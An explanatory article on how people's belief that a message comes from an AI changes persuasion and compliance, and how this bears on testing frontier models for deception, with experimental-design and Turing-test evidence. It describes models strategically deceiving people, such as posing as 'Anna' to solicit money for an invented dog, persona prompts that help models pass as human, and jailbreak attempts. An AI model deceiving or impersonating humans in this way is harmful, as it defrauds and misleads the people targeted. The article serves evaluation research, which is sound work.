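# How People React to Messages They Believe Come from an AI, and What This Means for Testing Deception and Persuasion in Frontier Models

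## The question and the terms it needs

How people respond to a message depends partly on who they think sent it. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have asked what changes when the apparent sender is a computer. For a long time, their findings mattered mainly to interface designers and to organisations that wanted staff to accept advice from statistical formulas. The findings now also matter for testing large language models, which learn from human writing and can write a fluent message, sign it with any name and answer the reply. People who test these models for dangerous abilities want to know how far a model could mislead or persuade people, and their results may depend on what they tell participants about the sender.

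Suppose a language model sends two people the same message: "A dog at the clinic needs an operation tonight, and the clinic is £40 short. Could you cover it?" One person reads it in a chat window headed "Support Assistant", next to a robot icon. The other receives it from "Anna, 25", under a photograph of a smiling woman. In both cases the dog is invented and the money would go to the same account.

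If the two recipients are equally likely to pay, a tester can run the whole study with the robot icon, which is simpler and more honest, and apply the result to both cases. If the recipient who sees Anna is twice as likely to pay, the robot-icon result badly understates what a fraudster could do with the same model, because the fraudster will pose as Anna. If the recipient who sees the robot is more likely to pay, perhaps because people assume that a machine has no reason to lie, the test overstates the danger from Anna.

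### Actual, stated and believed source

The phrase "who sent it" can mean three things here. The actual source is who or what produced the message, which in both windows is a model. The stated source, or label, is who or what someone tells the recipient produced it, which is an assistant in one window and a young woman in the other. The believed source is who or what the recipient thinks produced it, whatever the label.

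The actual, stated and believed sources of a message can easily differ. The man reading Anna's message may notice that she answers within a second at four in the morning and conclude that she is a bot. The actual source is then a model, the stated source is a human and the believed source is an AI. The reverse also happens, when a customer insists that a "virtual assistant" is a human employee with a script. Many people probably have no view about the source until someone asks them. Experimenters can choose the label but can't be sure that participants will believe it, so the effect of showing a label is a separate quantity from the effect of holding a belief.

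### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and compliance

Persuasion is influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, whether by fair or unfair methods. A message that sets out the clinic's fees and explains what £40 would pay for is persuasion. Some writers use the word only for fair methods. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, prefer the wide sense, which seems right for testing because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods, and a selective choice of true facts sits somewhere between the two. They exclude coercion. Persuasion in their sense works through a person's thinking or decision-making, and the person could in principle resist it.

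Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. If Anna adds that the vet will give up in five minutes, to leave the recipient no time to ring the clinic, she is manipulating him. Jones and Bergen emphasize concealment. They describe manipulation as covertly exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and say that a person who later works out what happened feels tricked.

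Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, such as the belief that there is a dog. "Deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model because philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions. Jones and Bergen drop the requirement and count any false belief a system induces as deception, including beliefs that come from facts a model has made up by accident. They reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true output but selectively produces deceptive output when its instructions or rewards favour it. That behavioural test is a workable reading of "deliberately". A model meets it by inventing the dog because its operator has told it to bring in donations, but not by getting the clinic's opening hours wrong.

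The name "Anna" is also a deception, whoever chose it, and would be one even if the dog were real. Any model that passes as a person has therefore already created a false belief, that it is human, before it creates any others.

Compliance is doing what someone has asked, such as paying, installing a program or revealing a password. A recipient who transfers £40 has complied, whether or not the message convinced him. He may have paid to end an uncomfortable conversation, while someone else may believe the whole message and still not pay. Belief about the source could easily affect one of these outcomes without affecting the other, so measuring changes in opinion is a poor substitute for measuring payments.

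### Why the believed source might make little difference

One well-known line of research suggests that Anna and the assistant will do about equally well. Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people automatically treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never evolved a way to tell real company from simulated company. *The Media Equation* recounts a congressional hearing on television violence where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet make a statement, and a senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with it.

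The research programme around this idea is called Computers Are Social Actors. Researchers take a rule from human social life and test whether people also follow it with machines. For example, people are polite when someone asks for an opinion of that person's own work. If they treat computers the same way, they should rate a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the rating than when a different one does.

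*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes people who behave as if computers warranted human treatment while knowing that they do not. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) calls this behaviour mindless. The theory does not claim that people mistake computers for humans, a confusion that Reeves and Nass considered rare. On this view, a recipient can be right about the source of a message and still respond no differently. If he is told that the Support Assistant is a program, he will agree, and then feel roughly as awkward about refusing it as he would about refusing Anna. He may also deny feeling awkward. Reeves and Nass thought these responses were unconscious, so asking people how a label affected them is a doubtful way of finding out.

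Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) give two conditions for this prediction in *Building a Stronger CASA*. The machine has to show enough social cues, and it has to seem like the source of the message instead of a channel for somebody else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough, though a stapler with googly eyes has too few. Reeves and Nass also accepted that people can think their way out of the social response, as a frightened viewer does by repeating that it's only a movie. This takes effort, is hard to keep up and tends to fail when people are tired or busy. They wrote that the old reflexes hold absent "a significant warning", and a banner announcing that the sender is an AI looks a lot like one. So the theory predicts almost no effect from a small robot icon, but is compatible with a real effect from a notice that nobody could miss, at least until the recipient's attention drifts.

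Nass and colleagues borrowed their procedure from experiments on human teams and repeated it with a computer as the teammate. All 56 students dealt with a computer, and the comparison with human partners came from the earlier literature. This design can show that a social rule extends to machines, but not that it applies with the same force. Testers need to know the difference in force, so this tradition offers only limited evidence on the present question.

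The classic experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can remember their users and adapt to them, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out. Gambino and colleagues argue that users have also changed, acquiring habits specific to machines over decades of practice and applying them as thoughtlessly as their habits for dealing with people. If that's right, the label determines which set of habits a person uses, and the prediction of "no difference" fails even for people who aren't thinking about the source.

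### Why it might depend on the task

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes the heuristics people use to judge whether online information is credible. A heuristic is a stored rule of thumb, such as "experts can be trusted". When something on the screen triggers the rule, the rule influences how people judge the content. The machine heuristic is the rule that if a machine chose something, the choice must be objective and free from ideological bias. Sundar's example was the selection of news stories.

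People apply a rule of this kind only if they notice the cue, the rule comes readily to mind and it bears on the judgement they are making. The last condition matters most here. Objectivity is useful in a news editor but much less so in someone offering comfort. Sundar therefore expected the machine heuristic to alternate with a social presence heuristic, based on the sense of dealing with a social being, which should help when the content is emotional. In the dog example, this predicts that the Support Assistant will do better when it quotes the clinic's fees and Anna will do better when she pleads.

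Objectivity is only one of the stock beliefs about machines. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which develops a questionnaire to measure these beliefs, lists six groups of descriptions that people attach to machines, some of them negative: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) separates a positive from a negative machine heuristic and examines whether traits such as distrust of other people or fear of AI explain which one a person applies. The common belief that machines feel nothing can also be positive or negative. It should count against a machine that offers sympathy, but might count in its favour with someone who has something embarrassing to admit.

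This flexibility is also a weakness. With enough stock beliefs on the list, testers can explain almost any result afterward by claiming that one of them was active. The account is of little use unless testers write down beforehand which belief the task should trigger and which way it should shift the results.

### Why influence might fall, or rise

The most familiar expectation is that people trust machines less. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. By "algorithm" they meant any evidence-based formula or rule for making forecasts. Earlier writers had suggested many reasons, including that algorithms cannot learn, that they ignore what is particular about a case, that they are dehumanising, and that people hold out for perfect forecasts. If the same aversion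 applies to messages, the Support Assistant will collect less than Anna whatever it writes.

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed a narrower thesis, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. A driver who shrugs off a bad detour taken on a hunch may stop trusting a satnav that chose the same detour. This does not imply that people distrust an algorithm they have never seen fail, and the researchers said that people might well be willing to trust one. Under this thesis, people talking to a chatbot would begin to penalize it for being an algorithm when they first see it make an error.

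Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complained that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Their title names the opposite tendency, to rely more on the same advice when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from a person. They gave participants identical numerical advice and changed only its label. To see how far each person moved, they used a measure called weight on advice:

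weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, gets advice of 120 and settles on 110 has a weight on advice of 0.5, while someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0.

Logg and colleagues also insisted on comparing reactions to an algorithm with reactions to a human adviser. People discount almost everybody's advice in favour of their own opinion, so a person who overrules an algorithm may be overconfident rather than particularly averse to machines, and only this comparison can separate the two. The researchers also expected algorithms to be more welcome where there is an external standard of accuracy, as in sports predictions, than in questions of personal taste.

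Aversion and appreciation both come from research on forecasts and estimates, which, unlike a plea for £40, don't ask the recipient for anything. Friestad and Wright's Persuasion Knowledge Model starts with what people know about persuaders and their tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with them. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) adapts the model to generative AI. Recipients may be less guarded if they think a program has nothing to gain, or more guarded if they think of the company behind it. The forecasting research doesn't settle which is more common.

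Evidence about attention is probably the best way to tell these accounts apart. According to Computers Are Social Actors, knowing that the sender is a machine affects people's behaviour only when they stop and think, so a careful reader should respond to the label more than a distracted one. In the standard theories of persuasion that Vonschallen and colleagues review, people rely on cues such as the source when they lack the motivation or ability to weigh the arguments, so the distracted reader should respond more. The contrast isn't absolute, since Sundar allowed that a heuristic can also bias careful reading.

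### Why this bears on frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and governments test such models partly to decide whether they are safe to release. Jones and Bergen argue that these evaluations should track specific real-world harms, including scams, in which the scammer can hide that the messages come from an AI. In a disclosed test, the testers tell participants that they are talking to an AI. This gives a fair estimate of what the model can do when people know it is an AI, for instance at a help desk. It may misestimate what the same model could do while passing as a person, and the theories above disagree about whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and by how much. If people resist Anna and the assistant equally, the disclosed test is adequate and there is little reason to run a more elaborate one. If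 people discount messages they believe come from a machine, the disclosed test will underestimate how well the model could deceive them in a scam that hides the AI. An undisclosed test, in which participants either aren't told which partner is the AI or are told that it is human, is closer to a real scam, but it requires deceiving the people who take part.

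## Separating the effect of belief from the effect of the words

To check whether a disclosed test is good enough, a tester might compare how much money a model collects when it openly calls itself an AI with how much human writers collect from another group. This comparison mixes the effect of the words with the effect of belief, because the two groups read different messages and also hold different beliefs about who wrote them. If the model's words increase the amount it collects and its label reduces it, the two effects can cancel, and the tester will wrongly conclude that neither exists.

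Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, complain that some researchers on synthetic faces changed only the picture and left viewers to guess where it came from, while others used real photographs and changed only what they told viewers. An experiment with only real photographs can't show how people respond to generated ones. Mitrevska and colleagues therefore varied both, showing AI-generated and real faces with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. This also produces false labels, which any test of scams needs.

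### The two-by-two design

The same design works for text. Suppose human writers and a model each write a plea for the dog at the clinic. Half the readers of each plea believe a human wrote it, and the other half believe an AI did. The table gives the share of readers who pay. All four rates are invented.

| | Readers believe a human wrote it | Readers believe an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human's words | 20% | 12% |
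| AI's words | 35% | 22% |

The difference down each column is the content effect, the change from having a model write the words while belief stays fixed. It is 35 − 20 = 15 points among readers who believe a human wrote the message and 22 − 12 = 10 points among those who believe an AI did. The difference across each row is the belief effect, the change from believing the author is an AI while the words stay fixed. It is 12 − 20 = −8 points for the human's words and 22 − 35 = −13 points for the AI's.

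The obvious comparison is between the bottom right cell (22%) and the top left cell (20%). The 2-point gap is the sum of a 15-point content effect and a −13-point belief effect. A tester who ran only those two cells would report that the model is about as persuasive as a person, but a fraudster who passed the same model off as a person would collect from 35% of readers.

The belief effect in this example is also 5 points larger for the AI's words than for the human's. Statisticians call a difference between two differences an interaction. When there is an interaction, the belief effect depends on whose words people are reading, and the average over both rows (here −10.5 points) matches the effect in neither row. The bottom row is the relevant one for a test of fraud by a model.

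Some studies use only AI-written messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave every participant a message written by GPT-4o and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. This is a sound way to study the label, but it can't show whether a human would have written something more or less persuasive. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) tests all four combinations of author and label, using relationship advice written by people or a language model and labelled as human or AI. Its second experiment repeated the label on every page, next to an icon, presumably so that participants would notice it.

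Conversations are harder to fit into the table than single messages. Testers can show two people the same letter under different labels, but they can't keep a chat the same, because someone who thinks he is talking to a machine may write shorter replies and give the model less to work with. Belief then has part of its effect by changing the words exchanged. Testers can leave the label out of the model's instructions so that the model doesn't adapt to it directly, but they can't stop the model from adapting to the person's replies.

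### Dilution

The table sorts readers by what they believe, whereas experimenters control only what they tell them. Where nearly everyone accepts the label, the difference is small. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human one. But a label can't change the mind of someone who already believes what it states, or of someone who refuses to believe it. If the label acts only through belief, then roughly:

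label effect = share of people whose belief the label changes × belief effect among those people

In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) show that, in survey experiments generally, a treatment's average effect equals the share of people it engages multiplied by its average effect on them, provided that it has no average effect on everyone else.

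Suppose that believing an AI wrote a message lowers compliance by 20 percentage points, which would be a very large effect. If an AI label changes what 3% of readers believe about the author, compliance across the whole group falls by 0.6 points, which almost any experiment would miss. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had a similar problem. It found almost no effect of an AI label, but 98% of people without the label said they had been talking to an AI, compared with 99% of those with it.

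A regulator who wants to know how a compulsory label would change people's reactions to chatbots that everybody already recognises should use the diluted label effect, because the same dilution will occur outside the experiment. But a tester can't use it to find out what happens when a model passes as a person.

### Recovering the belief effect

The obvious repair is to run the multiplication backwards:

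belief effect = label effect ÷ change in the share of people who believe the source is an AI

In the example, 0.6 ÷ 0.03 recovers the 20 points. This is an instrumental-variable estimate. The label is the "instrument", a randomly assigned influence on belief, and the division scales up its effect to account for the people whose belief it didn't change.

The method works well when the treatment strongly affects what people notice or believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used it on an intent disclosure, a notice telling people what the chatbot was trying to make them believe. About 79% of those who saw the notice remembered it, and about 1% of a comparison group who hadn't seen it thought they had, a difference of 77.7 percentage points. The notice reduced persuasion by 6.66 points on a 100-point scale. Dividing 6.66 by 0.777 gives an estimated reduction of 8.57 points among people who took the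 notice in.

The division relies on several assumptions that are doubtful for source labels. One, called the exclusion restriction, is that the label affects the outcome only by changing who people think the author is. A banner reading "You are chatting with an AI" might also suggest that the operator is honest, or remind people that scams exist. Either would change how many people pay without changing who they think the author is, and the division would wrongly count that change as an effect of belief.

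Another assumption, monotonicity, is that the label doesn't make anyone less likely to believe what it states. But some people who read "Anna is a real person" will wonder why anyone needed to mention it and start to doubt that she is.

The estimate also needs an accurate measure of belief, or at least one whose errors don't change the difference between the groups. Nakamura and Imai show how measurement error can distort the estimate by reanalysing an experiment on spotting false news, in which people read ten tips and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got any given question right, but only 66% got all three right. The original researchers counted only people with perfect scores as having absorbed the tips. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more people had absorbed them, so the conventional calculation divided by too small a number and gave too large an effect. Their method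 needs three separate checks and uses the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how many people each check misclassifies. The checks' errors must be independent after accounting for true belief and background characteristics, so asking "Was it an AI?" in three slightly different ways wouldn't work.

Even when all this holds, the estimate applies only to people whose beliefs the label changed. People who would have suspected a bot under any label may respond quite differently.

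The method gives very unreliable estimates when the label changes hardly any beliefs. In the earlier example, a label effect of 0.6 points and a 3% change in belief gave an estimate of 20 points. If chance makes the label effect 1 point too low, the estimate becomes −13 points, and if chance makes it 1 point too high, the estimate becomes 53. An error in the denominator is just as serious, since measuring the change in belief as 1% instead of 3% raises the estimate from 20 points to 60. For the AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, the label effect was 0.06 points with a standard error of 1.23, and the change in belief was about 1 percentage point. Dividing gives a belief effect of 6 points with a standard error of 123 on a 100-point scale.

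### Why guesses after the conversation mislead

If a study doesn't label the partner and instead asks people after the conversation whether they thought they were talking to an AI, comparing those who said yes with those who said no won't isolate the effect of belief. The conversation will already have affected both the outcome and the guess.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people chat with an unlabelled model posing as Anna and 350 of them pay £40. Suppose also that their beliefs about the source don't affect whether they pay. Afterwards the tester asks who Anna was. People who paid would rather not think they gave money to a bot, so only 20% of them answer "an AI", compared with 60% of those who didn't pay. The "AI" group then contains 70 payers out of 460 people (15%), and the "human" group contains 280 out of 540 (52%). The tester measures a belief effect of −37 percentage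 points, although the true effect is zero.

People's actual guesses about whether a message came from a bot do seem to depend on their reactions to it. University of Duisburg-Essen (2021) describes research by Wischnewski and colleagues on Twitter profiles, in which supporters of the Democratic president tended to suspect that Republican content came from bots, and vice versa. *Not our kind of crowd!* likewise reports that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots. This suggests that when a message fails to persuade people, they may be more likely to think a machine wrote it.

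The association can also run the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person and then say which they thought they had debated. Those who guessed "AI" had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than those who guessed "human". Their belief may have caused the difference, if people find it easier to concede to a machine. But Salvi and colleagues point out that people may instead have guessed "AI" because the arguments were so well written, and good arguments would have persuaded them whatever they believed about the source. The researchers make no causal claim, so citing the figure as evidence that people yield more readily to AI goes beyond what they concluded.

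A milder version of the same mistake is to assign labels at random and then drop everyone who didn't believe them. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but anything measured afterwards, including belief, may already reflect the treatment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) explains that selecting people by such a measure can make the groups differ again, in ways nobody has recorded. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the variable used to select people unchanged.

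Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment showing how selecting participants on something measured after treatment can distort a result. Telling some participants that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee lowered their support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. Among participants who saw the judge's politics as close to their own, the news appeared to increase support by 0.257. This was largely because Trump's endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing of it were themselves more conservative than the people who felt close to her without it. Of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 controlled for or selected on something measured after treatment.

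Dropping readers who disbelieve a source label probably makes the AI label look more harmful than it is. Readers who see through a human label on an AI's message are probably more suspicious than average, and suspicious people probably respond less favorably to whatever they read. Dropping them leaves the human-label group more trusting than it was, while equally suspicious readers in the AI-label group stay in because they believe their label, which is true. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 74 people failed the check under the human label and 29 under the AI label. Removing them changed the estimated gap between the labels from −1.04 to −1.82 points. Given how many people believed each label, correcting for the dilution caused by disbelievers should have changed it only to about −1.2. The rest of the change may be due to chance, but it is in the direction that selection would produce.

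A manipulation check may not measure what the experimenter thinks it does. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) reports an experiment in which people read a fictional news story about either a declining or a thriving economy and then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already thought about the economy. Similarly, someone convinced that chatbots are everywhere may answer "AI" when asked where a message came from, without having paid attention to the label.

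Asking for the guess before measuring the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Blackwell and colleagues describe a general trade-off between priming people with an early question and risking bias with a late one, and "Do you think Anna is a bot?" is a strong prime. The sensible approach is to ask afterwards, use the answers only to measure how much the labels changed beliefs, and compare everyone by the label they received.

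### Showing that a difference is small

Much of the argument over disclosed tests depends on claims that the label makes no difference, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with zero effect, but data from a small or noisy study are also compatible with many other effect sizes.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researcher names the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out effects below −3 and above 3. If both succeed, the researcher can conclude that any effect is smaller than 3 points. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set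 their bounds at 3.7 points in advance and obtained an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so their label's effect met the criterion for equivalence, though it would not have with bounds of 2 points.

Gallegos and colleagues didn't run such a test, but their interval for the effect of the AI label relative to the human label ran from −2.89 to 0.80 at the stricter 95% level. This excludes a 3-point loss of persuasion but not a 2-point loss.

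Choosing the bound requires judging consequences. For a safety test, a reasonable bound is the largest amount by which the test could understate a model's danger without changing the decision to release it. Someone who picks the bound after seeing the data can make almost any result pass.

Dilution also means that a label can pass a strict equivalence test while the effect of belief remains almost completely unknown. If a label changes what 3% of people believe about a message's source, a label effect between −2 and 2 points is compatible with a belief effect between −67 and 67 points.

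### How many people a test needs

For a comparison of two groups, a useful approximation is:

people per group = 16 × variance ÷ (effect)²

The 16 comes from the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, notes that this requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors away from zero. With n people in each group, the squared standard error of a difference is 2 × variance ÷ n. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which rounds to 16. (The 16 in Gelman's title is a different one.)

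For a yes-or-no outcome such as paying, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who comply. Detecting the 13-point belief effect in the bottom row of the table (35% against 22%) requires about 190 people per group. For an equivalence test, the multiplier is about 17 if the true effect is zero, so with compliance near 25%, a bound of 3 points requires about 3,600 people per group.

Detecting an interaction takes many more participants than detecting a main effect, which is the average effect over both halves of the sample. An interaction is the difference between two differences, each estimated from half the participants, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. An interaction of the same size as the main effect therefore takes four times as many people to detect, and one that is half the size, which Gelman considers a sensible default, takes sixteen times as many. In the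 invented table, about 480 people would be enough to detect the average belief effect of 10.5 points, while the 5-point interaction would need about 8,500.

Researchers often underestimate how many participants they need to detect an interaction. The blog Data Colada gives the example of a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect, followed by a two-by-two study that tests whether a change in circumstances removes it. With the same number of people per cell, the follow-up has only a 51% chance of success, even if the effect disappears entirely. Gelman calculates that if the interaction is half the size of the original effect and the total number of people stays the same, the chance falls to 10%, and the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. A small study that reports a large interaction between author and label deserves some suspicion for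 this reason alone.

Dilution, where the label changes only some people's beliefs about who wrote the message, raises the required sample size more than any other problem. This is because the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect. With compliance near 25%, finding a 20-point belief effect takes about 75 people per group if the label changes everyone's belief. If it changes the beliefs of only 3%, finding the same effect takes about 83,000 per group. Doubling that share would cut the number to a quarter, so a tester will usually gain more from a more convincing label than from recruiting more people.

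## What people assume when no one tells them who wrote a message

How much a label can do depends on what people would believe without it. That in turn depends on what they expect before they read anything and on the clues they notice once they do. Probability theory combines the two by multiplication:

odds of an AI after the clue = odds of an AI before it × (chance of the clue from an AI ÷ chance of the clue from a human)

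Suppose a man on a dating site thinks that one match in 20 is a bot, which is odds of 1 to 19. A match named Anna replies within a second at four in the morning, and he thinks a bot is ten times as likely as a woman to do that. The odds become 10 to 19, or a 34% chance that Anna is a bot. In a help-desk chat, the same man starts out 95% sure that he is talking to a bot. A typing error that a person is ten times as likely as a bot to make still leaves him 66% sure. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic, but it shows how a strong expectation can survive quite good evidence.

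### Two opposite expectations

People seem to assume by default that a human wrote a personal message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was thanking a close friend, applying to be a nanny, applying for a data analyst job or giving feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. One group of readers was told that Alex had written the email word by word, another that Alex had generated it with a chatbot and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. The fourth group was told nothing about who wrote it, and nothing in the recruitment or instructions had mentioned AI.

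Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a score with an average of about zero. Alex scored 0.39 among readers who knew that Alex had written every word and −0.94 among those who knew that Alex had used a chatbot, a very large gap. Readers with no information gave Alex 0.43, so they were at least as favourable as the first group.

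Zhu and Molnar turn these scores into an estimate of suspicion. They assume that an unsure reader's impression is a weighted average of the two certain ones:

impression = (1 − p) × impression of a human writer + p × impression of an AI user

Here p is the probability the reader gives to AI authorship. The group that knew either a person or an AI could have written the message scored Alex at 0.13, which makes p about 19%. The same calculation for the group with no information gives a value just below zero, with an upper limit of about 6% based on the confidence interval for its difference from the human group. These estimates assume that readers mark Alex down in proportion to their suspicion. Someone who is 20% suspicious may well not mark Alex down at all, in which case the true figures are higher.

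The readers were familiar with the technology. About 46% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point. But they didn't apply this knowledge to Alex. Zhu and Molnar's explanation is that the possibility doesn't occur to people until something draws their attention to it. Raising the possibility lowered Alex's score from 0.43 to 0.13, although the readers had learned nothing new about this email. This supports the earlier warning about asking people too soon whether a message came from a bot.

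The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a text apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same, and that readers who weren't told who wrote a message thought the sender had put in as much mental effort as readers who knew a human had written it. In The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more forgiving of a sender who had used it, but no quicker to suspect it. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers are much warier, and that the team is now testing whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people suspicious.

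A second, weaker example comes from medicine. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 82% of respondents were satisfied with a reply labelled as human, 81% with an unlabelled one and 78% with one labelled as AI. This fits the same pattern, but the AI label lowered ratings by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale compared with the human label, so the ratings are a poor guide to how many people suspected that an AI wrote the unlabelled reply.

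These results may not fully apply to Anna, because Alex is a real person in every version of the emails and the only doubt is whether Alex wrote them. Readers who marked Alex down often called it lazy to use a chatbot for a thank-you note. A man who suspects Anna wonders whether she exists, and that suspicion might come to mind more or less easily than doubt about who wrote an email. The emails were also imaginary, and nobody could reply to them.

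In a chat window, people can instead assume they are talking to an AI, as 98% did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled policy chat. The email and chat studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, but together they explain why the same label can have a large effect in one experiment and little in another. A label that confirms what people already assume changes few minds, so only an AI label can change many people's beliefs about who wrote a personal email, while the policy chat would have needed a human label.

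### Can people tell from the conversation?

A conversation provides more clues than an email about who wrote the messages. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, who both try to come across as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

In many recent versions of the Turing test, the interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is human. In one such test, people judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time. Some of them may have assumed that most witnesses were human. With two witnesses, the interrogator knows that exactly one is a machine, so the odds start out even, whatever the interrogator assumes about how common bots are.

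Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the two-witness version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side in what looked like an ordinary messaging app, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes before choosing. Messages could be at most 300 characters long, and the software delayed the model's replies according to their length. The median game had eight messages.

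Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, recent news and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as how much the study paid. In the persona set, they added instructions to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this character after trying five prompts on seven models, so the results show what a model can do after some tuning of the prompt.

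The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
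| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa with the persona 56% of the time. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but are less good at working out how to do so. A fraudster can supply the persona in a paragraph of instructions, so a test without one is little use for assessing fraud.

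Jones and Bergen's 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported only five-minute games. The 2026 version adds a replication with 15-minute games, in which conversations had a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa with the persona. LLaMa's 56% is lower than its 65% in the shorter Prolific games, but with about 150 games in each set, chance could easily account for the difference. Interrogators were no more accurate in games with more messages.

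LLaMa "passed" in the sense that its score wasn't significantly below 50%, which is weak evidence of no difference, as the previous section explained. It won 49 of 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5's 73% is much firmer. Interrogators noticed real differences but drew the wrong conclusion from them, rather than guessing, so anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which the model may match better than a given person does. They also note that the human witnesses, unlike the model, hadn't been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

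#### What interrogators looked for

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, which Jones and Bergen suggest is because models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

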